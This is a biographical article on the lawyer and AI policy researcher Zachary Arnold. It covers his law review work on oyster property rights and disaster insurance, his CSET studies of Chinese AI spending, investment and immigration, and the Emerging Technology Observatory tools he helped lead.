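# Zachary Arnold: from law to AI policy research and the Emerging Technology Observatory

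## Who is Zachary Arnold, and what did he do before CSET?

Zachary Arnold is an American lawyer who became an artificial intelligence (AI) policy researcher. He is best known for his work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. He studied AI investment and skilled immigration there, and later led the Emerging Technology Observatory, CSET's free public platform of data tools.

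### Education and legal career

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published the fullest account of Arnold's early career, a one-paragraph biography titled *Zachary Arnold*, when he testified before it in 2021. The biography lists his degrees and jobs without dates, so the chronology has to come from other records, and parts of it remain unclear.

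Arnold earned his first degree at Harvard in Social Studies, an interdisciplinary programme in social theory and the social sciences, and graduated summa cum laude, probably in 2010. Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *2009–2010 Student Prize Recipients* lists a Zachary Carl Arnold of the class of 2010, who won a $4,000 Hoopes Prize for a project on the Supreme Court, the common law and environmental values. Khan's student newspaper report, *24 Juniors Elected to Phi Beta Kappa*, lists a Zachary C. Arnold among those elected to the honour society the year before. The name, the honours and the environmental subject all fit, but no source states outright that this is the same person.

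Before CSET, Arnold was an associate at a law firm, a judicial clerk, and a researcher and producer of documentary films, according to his USCC biography. If that list is in reverse chronological order, as such lists usually are, he worked on the films first, perhaps between college and law school. The biography doesn't name them. TCM's film database entry *Zach Arnold* credits someone of that name as associate producer of *The Unknown Known* (2013), a documentary about former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, but nothing confirms that this is the same person.

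Arnold studied at Yale Law School, where he was an editor of the student-run *Yale Law Journal*. *Against the Tide* (Arnold, 2015), a student article he wrote for the journal, lists 2015 as the expected year of his J.D., the standard American law degree. He then clerked on the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Clerks research cases and help a judge draft opinions, usually for a year or two. He next worked at Latham & Watkins, a large international law firm, as an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner. He was still there in August 2018, when the *Environmental Law Reporter* printed a shortened version of his second law review article, *Preventing Industrial Disasters in a Time of Climate Change* (Arnold, 2018). Years later, his author profile at the law and security publication Lawfare, *Zachary Arnold*,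 still described him as an attorney.

### Oysters and the theory of property

The USCC biography mentions writing in "leading law reviews" but gives no titles. Two articles under the name Zachary C.M. Arnold match that description. The first is by a Yale law student and the second by a Yale law graduate, whom the 2018 version identifies as a Latham associate.

The first is a study of oyster fishing in nineteenth-century Connecticut that challenges a standard theory of how ownership develops. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1967 that new property rights tend to emerge when a change in circumstances makes them worth more to society than they cost. While a resource is plentiful, open access does little harm. Once it becomes valuable, people take too much, and nobody invests in it because others may collect the return. Private ownership solves both problems but requires fences, surveys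 and guards, so it should spread as soon as the gains exceed those costs. Oysters became a favourite example. The economists Richard Agnello and Lawrence Donnelley found, in mid-twentieth-century data, that labour productivity tended to be higher in states with stronger private rights in oyster grounds.

Connecticut's oyster laws at first developed much as Demsetz's theory would predict. In 1762 New Haven banned harvesting during the spawning season, and under a state law of 1784 two dozen coastal towns set seasons and catch limits. The wild beds kept shrinking. Oystermen began planting young oysters on bare seabed and returning for them when they had grown. This made sense only if they could keep others off, so the legislature let them stake out plots in 1845 and hold permanent titles from 1855, with a limit of two acres each. Steam power made that limit impractical in the 1870s, because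 a steamer needed far more ground to pay for itself. In 1875 Henry Rowe, a prominent New Haven grower, had to enlist 58 co-claimants to assemble a single tract of 128 acres.

In April 1881 the legislature split the seabed instead of taking the obvious next step of privatising all of it. Towns kept control of the waters near the shore. Further out, three state commissioners could grant permanent private rights over areas of any size, but only where there had been no natural oyster bed for ten years. The natural beds stayed open to all Connecticut residents, and steamers could not work them. *Against the Tide* is an attempt to explain why this mixture of rules lasted well into the twentieth century.

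Arnold's answer is partly economic. The public beds were less open in practice than in law, because local men kept strangers away by stealing their anchors and hiding their boats. In 1890 a New Haven oysterman who refused to leave the beds at the mouth of the Housatonic River found his boat adrift with its sails cut. The public and private beds also supplied each other. Oyster spawn drifts before it settles, so the private farms constantly restocked the public beds around them. The overfished public beds yielded oysters too small to eat, which private growers bought as seed and raised to full size. By the late 1880s, seed from outside the state accounted for less than a tenth of Connecticut's harvest.

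Politics explains the rest. Hundreds of voters made their living from the natural beds with small sailing boats. The public associated the beds with the independent working man at a time of widespread anger at monopolies, and a congressman and a former governor came to the state capitol to make sure their party did not let the oystermen down. Dividing the seabed let legislators give each side nearly all it wanted in its own territory, whereas a single compromise rule would have left both dissatisfied.

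Arnold built on the work of the legal scholar Henry Smith, who had used "semicommons" for resources that are private at some times and common at others. Smith's example was the medieval open field, where villagers grew grain on their own strips and then grazed a shared herd across all of them. The herd's manure fertilised the soil for the next crop. Arnold showed that a similar exchange can take place between neighbouring areas at the same time. He also argued that a mixed system may survive because it settles a political fight, a function that earlier studies had set aside to focus on efficiency.

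Arnold's political argument is better documented than his economic one, because newspapers of the day described the lobbying in detail. The economic argument depends more on inference. Arnold has no figures for what full privatisation would have yielded, and he says only that the 1881 law "likely" helped the informal rules to survive. He also accepts that the public beds were overfished and infested with starfish, which nobody had a reason to clear while rivals were dredging for oysters. His evidence shows that a divided system could last and prosper for decades, but it cannot settle whether Connecticut would have produced more oysters without one, and he does not claim that it can.

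### Insurance against coastal disasters

The second article, which proposes a law, opens with a 2005 oil spill in Meraux, Louisiana. Hurricane Katrina's storm surge tore a refinery's oil tank off its foundations and spilled more than a million gallons into the surrounding streets. Rising seas and stronger storms will make such accidents more likely. In the full-length original, published in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, Arnold (2017) asked why coastal companies do so little to prevent these accidents.

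He gave two reasons. First, companies do not expect to pay for all the damage. Victims have to prove what caused their losses and what those losses are worth, and a company facing claims it cannot meet can declare bankruptcy. A firm with $10 million in assets that does $100 million of harm loses at most the $10 million, so it has little reason to spend money preventing the other $90 million. Second, the danger is uncertain and mostly distant, and even sophisticated businesses respond badly to such risks.

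Building codes and zoning rules are the usual remedy, but they require regulators to know a great deal about each plant and tend to treat very different plants alike. Subsidies require much of the same knowledge, and taxpayers pay for them. Arnold preferred a financial assurance mandate, which requires a company to prove in advance that it can pay for the harm it might cause. The company can do so by buying insurance, having a third party guarantee payment through a surety bond, setting money aside, or showing the regulator that it can cover the loss itself. American law already required this for underground fuel tanks, oil shipping, nuclear reactors and mines. Arnold cited research from Michigan, where compulsory private insurance for underground tanks significantly reduced leaks and led owners to close the sites most likely to leak.

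Of these options, Arnold wanted the law to require private insurance. An insurer that undercharges dangerous plants will attract more of them and lose money, and it will lose safe plants as customers if it overcharges them. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to measure risk accurately, inspect their clients and reward precautions with lower premiums. With insurance, the company has to pay every year for the risk of a disaster that is remote and uncertain. The regulator only has to check that the policy exists and covers enough, which a state or town with few staff can manage. Judging whether a company is sound enough to insure itself is much harder, and Arnold noted that even sophisticated regulators had struggled with it.

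The mandate would cover only harms for which companies are already legally liable, up to the full cost of cleaning up a worst-case spill. It would apply to plants in federal flood zones that hold enough hazardous material to fall under existing disclosure rules. Arnold conceded that critics had found the federal flood maps both too broad and too narrow, but he defended them as a workable start. He attached a draft ordinance that local governments could adapt.

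He first addressed the objection that insurance would cost too much. He thought it was unlikely to be very expensive and that its price would not necessarily drive industry away. He added that society might be better off if some plants did have to close or move. This follows from the logic of the scheme, because a premium too high for a plant to afford is a sign of how much harm insurers expect the plant to cause.

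His own diagnosis raises a harder problem for compulsory insurance. An insurer pays only what the law would make the company pay, so insurance helps when the company is bankrupt but not when a victim cannot prove what caused the damage. The premium also will not reflect losses that never lead to successful claims.

The article was also read outside universities. The Environmental Law Institute and Vanderbilt University Law School published the shortened version with four responses in their *Environmental Law and Policy Annual Review* (2018). One response was by Rachel Cleetus, an economist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group. In *Financial Assurance Mandates*, Cleetus (2018) called the proposal compelling, but her subtitle described such mandates as "no substitute for agency expertise and oversight". She was disagreeing with a central part of Arnold's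 scheme, which relied on insurers to write and enforce the detailed rules that a public agency would otherwise have to produce.

### The move to CSET

Georgetown University launched CSET in January 2019 to study the security implications of new technologies, especially AI. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes money chiefly for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said this network was drawing lawmakers towards speculative long-term dangers and rules that would suit the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy stressed in response that Horizon was a separate organisation.

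Unlike most policy institutes, CSET paired its policy analysts with its own data science team. An analyst who wanted to know how much money was flowing into Chinese AI companies, for example, could work with colleagues who gathered and classified the records. Dewey Murdick was the team's founding director. According to *Dr. Dewey Murdick*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security, he had previously run science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, and helped to found an office for anticipatory intelligence at the US intelligence community's research agency. He later became CSET's interim director. Arnold joined the analysts as a research fellow.

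Arnold joined CSET in the first nine months of 2019, though the public record does not give the exact date. He was at Latham & Watkins in August 2018, and CSET was founded the following January. The earliest dated publication on his CSET alumni page, *Zachary Arnold*, is a September 2019 report on the American AI workforce. He probably started some time before September, since such a report takes months to prepare. Neither CSET nor the USCC gives a reason for his move from legal practice to AI policy.

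## What did he research as a CSET fellow?

Much of Arnold's research as a CSET fellow tested the popular claim that China was outspending the United States on AI. He usually wrote with colleagues, several of them data scientists.

### How much was China spending on AI?

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would be spending at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson's method is not public, and the estimate did not refer specifically to government money or to research. Commentators nevertheless repeated the $70 billion as if it were a government research budget. An article in The Hill compared it with the $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

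Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated how much the Chinese government spent on AI research and development (R&D) in 2018. China publishes no such figure, so they started with the finance ministry's total for science and technology, $120.7 billion. About $63.3 billion of this fell into categories that match the usual definition of R&D, with $9.4 billion going to basic research and $53.9 billion to applied research and experimental development, which turns research results into working products. For each of these two pools, they found a grant programme whose projects they could inspect, estimated the share that went to AI, and applied that share to the whole pool.

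For basic research, they used the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. They searched a database of its grants for terms such as "machine learning", and the matching grants made up 3.1 percent of the money. The foundation's own statistics put the share at 1.2 percent for AI, or 3.2 percent with automation included. A share of 1 to 3 percent implied spending of $90 million to $290 million.

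For applied work, Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programs, through which the government invites bids for specified projects. They reviewed 40 funding calls containing 594 projects. Under a strict standard, which required an explicit reference to AI, intelligent systems or AI methods, 22 projects counted as AI. A looser standard that included anything "smart", autonomous or robotic raised the number to 85. The calls didn't give project budgets, so they assumed that the projects in each programme shared its money equally, which put AI's share between 3 and 13 percent. They lowered the upper figure to 10 percent because many of the "smart" projects probably spent heavily on hardware. Their final estimate was $1.6 billion to $5.4 billion.

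Military research was the hardest part to estimate because the ministry's report did not explain $44.8 billion of the science and technology total. Earlier scholars had presumed that such gaps included defence spending. To find an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold treated the whole amount as military, though they thought this highly unlikely. They assumed that 60 percent of it was R&D and that 1 to 10 percent of that R&D concerned AI, which added between $300 million and $2.7 billion to their estimate.

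Acharya and Arnold put the grand total at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, with "very low certainty". They asked readers to conclude only that China had probably spent a few billion dollars. They were more confident that it had not spent tens of billions, because China's entire reported public R&D budget was about $63 billion, and spending $30 billion on AI would have used up nearly half of it. This argument is stronger than the estimate because it does not require deciding which projects count as AI. It still relies on the official total, but they noted that political pressure to raise R&D spending would tempt Chinese officials to overstate that figure rather than hide it.

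American plans for the 2020 fiscal year were of a similar size, at nearly $1 billion for civilian AI research and about $4 billion for defence. The press noted the contrast with earlier claims, as in the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. The military estimate remains the weak point. The same newspaper reported on a later CSET study of more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts, which found that China's armed forces could be spending as much on AI as America's, or more. The two studies do not contradict each other, because equipment contracts are not research budgets, but the later one shows how much a count of R&D alone can leave out.

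### Guidance funds

Some of the larger claims about China also drew on its guidance funds, public-private investment funds that steer capital into favoured industries. A ministry, province or city creates a fund, announces a fundraising target and usually supplies 20 to 30 percent of the money. It seeks the rest from outside investors, and may offer to give up some of its return or absorb their losses. The fund then buys stakes in companies, pays for projects such as industrial parks, or invests in smaller funds that do the same.

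In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Acharya and Arnold showed how little of the announced money was likely to reach AI in a given year. They found 48 funds that might plausibly invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. Guidance funds as a group had raised at most a third of their targets, which would mean no more than about $209 billion for these 48. If they invested a fifth of that each year, the unusually fast pace of China's national chip fund, they would have spent about $40 billion across all industries in 2018. AI's share might have been $2 billion to $8 billion. Acharya and Arnold suspected that even this was too high, and little of it would have paid for research.

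Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) looked at the funds more closely in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, using hundreds of Chinese-language documents, including audits, interviews and official policies. CSET published the main findings separately in a shorter report, *Chinese Government Guidance Funds*. By early 2020, China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). They had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), 43 percent of the target.

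In 2018, China's National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. Local governments copied one another, so one western province had several funds for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals alone. Officials also avoided risk. A state financial news outlet reported that about 6 percent of guidance fund investments went to the earliest-stage companies and 31 percent to mature ones. Many of the "outside" investors were state-owned. No private investor joined the first phase of the national chip fund, whose shareholders included the state tobacco company.

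Luong and colleagues still thought the funds were very likely better than the direct subsidies they were meant to replace. A fund can wait years for a return, which many private investors will not do. When a gearbox maker in Weifang, Shandong province, ran short of capital, local officials set up a fund to help it build a production line. Some funds with professional managers were also raising and investing money successfully. The evidence of failure is more reliable than the evidence of success, because much of it comes from the state's own auditors, while several of the success stories come from officials and fund managers describing their own work.

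### Private investment in AI companies

To measure private investment in AI, researchers must first decide which companies to count. In *Identifying AI-Related Companies*, Arnold, Gelles and Rahkovsky (2020) argued that this choice should depend on the purpose. A researcher worried about foreign access to sensitive technology needs a different list from one trying to predict the next scientific advance.

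They tested the idea on 164 companies, each of which had hired at least two recent PhDs from leading American AI programmes. They ranked the companies by number of such hires, AI publications, papers at top AI conferences, and AI patents. IBM came first for patents but 30th for conference papers. Facebook was second for hires and 21st for patents. LinkedIn was ninth for conference papers and had no AI patents that they could find. The test favoured companies that recruit from American universities, and they admitted that their threshold was somewhat arbitrary. CSET later built PARAT, a public tool that compares companies on similar measures.

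Arnold took a broader approach in *Tracking AI Investment*, a September 2020 CSET paper he wrote with Ilya Rahkovsky and Tina Huang. They used two commercial databases, Crunchbase and Refinitiv, to find AI companies that were not listed on a stock exchange. They then added up equity investment (money paid for ownership) in those companies from 2015 to 2019, counting venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions.

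In 2019 these companies attracted nearly $40 billion in disclosed investment across more than 3,100 deals. American companies received 64 percent of it. Arnold published the figures for the leading countries in a summary for the Brookings Institution, *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*:

| Country | Disclosed investment, 2019 | Growth since 2015 | Estimated total, 2019 | Deals, 2019 |
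|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $25.2 billion | 194% | $47.5 billion | 1,412 |
| China | $5.4 billion | 71% | $7.2 billion | 297 |
| Israel | $3.1 billion | 1,109% | $5.6 billion | 141 |
| United Kingdom | $1.7 billion | 189% | $2.6 billion | 259 |
| Canada | $0.9 billion | 307% | $1.6 billion | 129 |

Investment in Chinese AI companies grew roughly fivefold between 2015 and 2017, which helps explain the alarm in the American press, and then fell sharply. Chinese investors were also less active in the United States than many people feared. Publicly named Chinese investors took part in 2 percent of American AI deals in 2019, down from 5 percent in 2016, though Arnold warned that others might be hidden behind foreign subsidiaries. A separate CSET brief listed on his alumni page found that more foreign investors in top American AI startups came from China than from any other country.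 Both findings can be true, because Chinese investors can be the largest foreign group and still take part in few deals overall.

The disclosed totals leave out deals whose prices were private. CSET estimated those prices from other data and concluded that the true market could be twice as large. Even the higher estimate excludes investment in listed companies and large technology companies' internal spending on AI.

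The databases also fail to label many companies as AI companies. In *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, Arnold, Boisson and colleagues (2021) trained software to search Chinese news and web pages for companies involved in AI, and it found 888. The two databases they checked, one of them Crunchbase, included 97 percent of these companies but described only 21 percent as AI-related. The researchers examined 40 of the unlabelled companies by hand and found that 28 were Chinese companies doing meaningful AI work. Some of the 28, such as a television manufacturer, were large businesses with a few AI products and would not have belonged in a count of companies focused on AI, but others would have. The 2020 report may therefore have undercounted Chinese activity, although Arnold and his co-authors expected similar gaps in the American data.

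The sums have since grown sharply. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put private AI investment in 2025 at $344.7 billion, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. American companies received $285.9 billion of it and Chinese companies $12.4 billion. Stanford and CSET count differently, so the totals give only a rough idea of the growth, but the American lead over China went from less than five to one in CSET's 2019 figures to 23 to one in Stanford's. A few very large deals now make up much of the total. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 AI VC Trends Preview* (2025) includes a single $13 billion investment in the AI company Anthropic, about a third of all the disclosed investment CSET found for 2019. CSET has continued its own series through its public Country Activity Tracker. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which republishes the series, notes that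 around 40 percent of deals still have no public price.

### Immigration and foreign students

Arnold's research on the workforce was mostly about immigration, and he wrote much of it with Huang and Remco Zwetsloot, another CSET researcher. They argued that American AI depended on people born abroad and that government policy was making it harder for them to come and stay.

Their main evidence was that more than 80 percent of international students who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years, a finding that Zwetsloot and Arnold publicised in an opinion article. It suggests that the country keeps most of the foreign experts it trains. However, CSET had published the figure by 2020, so it must describe people who graduated in about 2015 or earlier. It cannot show whether later graduates, who faced different visa rules and better prospects elsewhere, would also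 stay.

Arnold thought they might not. He pointed out in Defense One that limits on green cards, which give permanent residence, had not changed in decades, while newer policies had made immigration slower, costlier and less certain. CSET compared the American system with those of four economic competitors, including the United Kingdom, Canada and France. It also found a 75 percent increase in the number of US residents advancing through Express Entry, Canada's main programme for skilled immigrants. The increase was a warning sign, though it does not show how many of these people worked in AI. In September 2020 CSET published a report defending Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates of American universities work in the country for a limited time on their student visas.

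The sharpest dispute was over students from China. Supporters of a ban on Chinese science and engineering students feared that the students would take home valuable knowledge their government could put to military use. Arnold accepted part of this argument. His *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) described heavy Chinese investment in monitoring, acquiring and adapting foreign technology, and signs that the state could commandeer private companies.

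Zwetsloot and Arnold nevertheless opposed a ban, arguing that turning talented people away would damage the United States' own capacity for innovation. The stay rate supports their argument, because students who remain in the country mostly use their training there. But it does not fully answer the security concern. A few graduates with access to sensitive work could do serious harm even if nearly all the others stayed, and an average for all foreign students may not hold for those from one country. Arnold's work on research security dealt with this narrower risk. His alumni page lists a September 2020 report that proposed a new public-private institution to help researchers and the government protect sensitive work together.

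### Testimony on investment in China

Arnold testified on 19 March 2021 at a hearing on American investment in Chinese companies. In its last weeks, the Trump administration had restricted investment in companies it linked to the Chinese military, and the new Biden administration appeared likely to continue the policy. In the transcript, *Hearing on U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex* (2021), co-chair Bob Borochoff warned that American investors might be unknowingly strengthening China's defence industry.

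Arnold doubted that cutting off American investment would achieve much. China's technology companies were not short of capital, he said, partly because their government intervened heavily to provide it. Foreign investors were active but not central, and Chinese companies depended more on foreign expertise than on foreign money. Stopping Americans from buying shares on mainland Chinese exchanges was therefore unlikely to make a meaningful difference. Broader restrictions might have more effect but could also significantly harm American investors.

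He also warned against taking comfort from American technological leads. Chinese companies had joined the leaders in facial recognition with techniques that had been widely used for only a few years. Even a lasting lead might give the United States little power over China, because the two economies were so entangled. American drug companies used ingredients made in China, for example, and American chip companies relied on sales in China to fund their research.

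Arnold recommended that any restrictions be well targeted, based on better information and agreed with allies. He thought that strengthening American advantages in areas such as skilled labour would probably do more good, as he also argued in his immigration research.

His reasoning works better for shares bought on an exchange than for venture capital. Venture investors often bring advice and contacts as well as money, and Arnold's own work on guidance funds described Chinese officials who valued professional investors for that reason. If American venture capitalists offer the same help, China's abundance of capital is not enough to show that their investments are harmless.

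The commission took a harder line in November 2021, calling for restrictions on American investment in China, as O'Keeffe (2021) reported in *U.S. Should Restrict Investment in China Due to Security Concerns, Panel Says*. In August 2023 President Biden ordered controls on investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's rules, which took effect in January 2025, ban some deals, require investors to report others, and largely exempt publicly traded shares. Congress wrote a broader version into law in December 2025.

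Arnold also held a fellowship with the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. His alumni page mentions it but does not give dates or describe his work there. His March 2021 USCC biography does not mention it, so he probably took it up later.

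## What did he do at the Emerging Technology Observatory, and where is he now?

From 2022, Arnold helped lead the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at CSET, first as Analytic Lead and then as Project Lead. His earlier research on investment had relied on commercial databases and colleagues who could process them, and his new job was to help people who had neither.

### Launch and leadership

CSET launched the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) on 28 September 2022. In its launch announcement, ETO argued that there was plenty of information about new technology but that most people could not use it. Research articles, patents, job advertisements and financial records come in different formats, and someone has to collect, clean and link them before anyone can compare countries or companies. ETO would do this work and publish the results as free tools. The Musk Foundation and Open Philanthropy,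 CSET's main funder, supported it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation later funded some of its work on classifying research.

ETO started with three tools. The Map of Science, which CSET had already been developing, groups research articles that cite one another, so users can find a fast-growing topic without knowing the right search terms. The Country Activity Tracker compares countries' AI research, patents and investment. The Supply Chain Explorer is a guide to the materials, equipment and companies involved in making advanced computer chips. Arnold presented all three at the launch event, as recorded in CSET's *Introducing the Emerging Technology Observatory*. In May 2023, ETO added the Research Almanac, which tracks trends in research. Later that year it added ORCA, which tracks open-source software used in research, and Scout, which helps readers find Chinese-language writing on technology.

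Arnold was still Analytic Lead in December 2024, according to the author notes in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, which he wrote with Aiken, Dunham and Melot (2024). He later became Project Lead. According to his CSET alumni page, he was responsible for product strategy, research, analytic writing and work with users. Jennifer Melot, the Technical Lead, had been a senior software engineer on CSET's data team, according to her CSET profile, *Jennifer Melot*. Catherine Aiken directed data science for CSET as a whole in 2024.

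In the Research Almanac's documentation, ETO credits Arnold with the tool's concept, alongside Melot and Dewey Murdick, and with its design and analysis, alongside Melot and Brian Love. Melot and Love did the engineering, and Arnold wrote the documentation himself. He therefore helped decide what the tool should measure and was responsible for explaining its limits. He also discussed this kind of data in the press, speaking to The Economist about the growth of Chinese science and to Nature about China's research into future computing hardware.

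### PARAT

PARAT, the Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker, grew out of the 2020 paper by Arnold and colleagues on identifying AI companies. CSET had a test version online by August 2021. Users could set their own search criteria, for example to find Chinese companies with at least five AI patents.

In June 2024, ETO released a new version that covered hundreds of companies, including the whole S&P 500 index of large American firms, and added figures on their workers. ETO credits the concept and design of the underlying data to Arnold, Rebecca Gelles and Ngor Luong. Gelles had co-written the 2020 paper, and Luong had worked with Arnold on guidance funds. The broad coverage drew attention to companies that few people think of as AI businesses. CSET's *America's emerging AI leaders* (2024) records that when ETO ranked S&P 500 companies by their AI patents, research and workforce, the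 news site Semafor asked in its headline whether America's emerging AI leaders were "Amazon, Walmart and Wells Fargo".

The worker figures were the least reliable because they came from LinkedIn profiles. China and Russia block LinkedIn, and people in many other countries use it less than Americans do. ETO warned users to treat the figures for companies outside the United States with extreme caution. The patent figures made newer companies look less active than they were, because patent offices can take years to publish applications. According to its documentation, ETO last updated the worker figures in late 2024 and the rest of the data in October 2025. It closed PARAT on 11 May 2026 but left the data online to download.

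### AGORA

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, was closer to Arnold's legal training. It collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. ETO built it with Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab, releasing a test version in July 2024 and the official version that December. Arnold was the first author of the paper that describes it, *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024), which argued that people were debating new AI rules without a reliable record of the existing ones or a common set of terms for comparing them.

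A document qualifies for AGORA only if it deals directly and substantively with AI. Federal guidance on applying the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to AI would qualify, but the Act itself does not, even though it may apply to a discriminatory algorithm. This rule keeps the collection manageable, but it also means that a company cannot rely on AGORA to find every law that affects its products. Arnold and his co-authors acknowledged this, and gave securities regulation and ordinary liability law as other examples of what AGORA leaves out.

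An annotator reads each document in full, writes a summary and decides which of 77 labels apply. The labels cover the risks and harms the document addresses, the methods of regulation, the incentives to comply and the parts of the economy affected. A second annotator then checks the work. Some large laws, such as the annual US defence act, contain scattered provisions on AI, and the annotators split these into separate entries.

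To test the process, two separate pairs of annotators labelled the same 21 documents. Their overall agreement was 0.83 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.43 to 1, so searches for some themes will be much more dependable than for others.

Careful reading also made AGORA slow to build. In July 2024 it had 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of which were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. By the official release it also had hundreds of documents from other sources, including US states and China, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO)'s *Know more about AI policy*. ETO later brought in teams from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University to add documents faster, as it explained in *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration*.

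### Counting AI safety research

In April 2024 ETO reported that safety research made up only 2 percent of all AI research. ETO made several decisions to arrive at that number, starting with what to count.

AI safety has no authoritative journal and no standard category in research databases, so the Emerging Technology Observatory wrote its own definition and published it in June 2023. An article counts if its main subject is making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with few harmful side effects. This covers aligning AI with human values, as well as explaining AI decisions, reducing bias, testing systems and protecting them against hostile inputs. It excludes general work on accuracy and most research on privacy or public policy. An article on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but one arguing that AI developers should favour utilitarian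 ethics probably would not.

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. To test the definition, other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 articles. The labels agreed only 75 percent of the time, so no automatic count can be very exact.

The team then added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 simple rules, most of them based on keywords, text patterns or dates. The rules produced rough labels, which the team used to train a statistical model called a classifier. ETO ran the classifier on AI articles with an English title or abstract in its Merged Academic Corpus, a private database that held about 260 million scholarly articles at the time.

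ETO published its first results in *The state of global AI safety research* and updated them a year later in *Still a drop in the bucket*:

| | April 2024 count | April 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 |
| Growth over the period | 315% | 312% |
| Share of all AI research | 2% | about 2% |
| Safety articles with American authors | 40% | 30% |
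| Safety articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% |
| Most-cited safety articles with American authors | 58% | 44% |

The two counts have five years in common, so the extra 15,000 articles do not represent one year's growth. The second count adds 2023 and drops 2017, and ETO also keeps adding older articles to its database. Safety research could quadruple and remain a small part of the field because the rest of AI research was growing too. However, the 2 percent seems to be an average for the whole period, so the share could have been higher in the later years.

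The fall in the American share is harder to explain. For the most-cited articles, ETO mentioned a drop of only "a couple percentage points" relative to European authors and cautioned that it might not be meaningful. But its figures show that the American share fell 14 points while the European share rose two. Gaps in the data on where authors work may be part of the reason.

The classifier also made mistakes. In tests, 73 percent of the articles it marked as safety research matched the human labels, and it found 80 percent of the articles that people had marked as safety research. These errors partly cancel out, so if the same rates applied to the whole database, 45,000 marked articles would correspond to about 41,000 actual safety articles (45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798).

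The rates may not apply, though, because ETO chose many of its examples for their likely connection to safety. Judging by the scores in its documentation, roughly three in ten test articles were about safety, a far higher proportion than in AI research generally. False positives usually make up more of the results when relevant articles are rare. But most AI articles are probably easier to rule out than the borderline ones in the test.

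ETO and many other foreign organisations have lost access to some Chinese journals, so its count of safety articles is too low and understates China's contribution. The effect on safety's share of AI research is less clear, because the database also lacks Chinese articles on every other AI subject. Semafor, which had early access to the first count, reported that 5 percent of American authors' AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1 percent of Chinese authors' papers. If articles published only in Chinese follow the same pattern, including them would lower the worldwide share.

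ETO also cannot count research that companies don't publish. Semafor noted that OpenAI did not appear in the study as a major contributor, and that big technology companies were publishing less. Some of their unpublished work concerns safety and some does not, so nobody outside the companies can tell how including it would change the percentage.

Semafor also pointed out that CSET had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Dustin Moskovitz is a prominent supporter of AI safety. A finding that the world does little safety research suits that cause, but ETO's broad definition produced a larger share than a count limited to the most extreme dangers would have.

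In a more recent count of papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), the share classed as safety research was much higher, at 8.3 percent in 2026, up from 0.3 percent in 2019. The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS had not yet taken place.

This figure isn't comparable with ETO's, so the difference between them doesn't show that the share of safety research has quadrupled. The conference count covers a few selective venues, whereas ETO tried to cover all public AI research in English. Their definitions of safety also differ, because ETO's includes fairness and some work on reliability and explanation, which fall into separate categories in the conference count.

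The biggest difference between the two sets of figures is the dates they cover. From 2019 to 2023, safety papers made up just under 1 percent of the conference total, less than ETO's estimate of 2 percent for nearly the same years. The conference share then jumped to 4.2 percent in 2024 and 6.1 percent in 2025. ETO's estimate predates that jump, so it should not be used as a current estimate. The conference figures don't measure how much the share has risen in AI research as a whole.

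ETO names no author for either post, so it is unclear how much of the analysis Arnold did. He helped design the Research Almanac, which supplied the figures, but ETO credits James Dunham and Christian Schoeberl with developing its article classifiers.

Arnold helped write up a faster way of sorting articles. To find research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, Aiken and colleagues had one such model summarise each article and then decide from the summary whether it was relevant. This method required far fewer hand-labelled examples and identified 58,764 relevant publications since 2010. In a test sample, it found every relevant article, and 88 percent of its choices were correct. ETO's documentation still describes the older method for AI safety.

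### Departure from CSET

Arnold had left CSET by 25 June 2026, when its website listed him among its alumni. His Lawfare author profile still called him ETO's analytic lead in late July, but that was out of date because he had become Project Lead before he left. The public record doesn't show when he left or where he works now.

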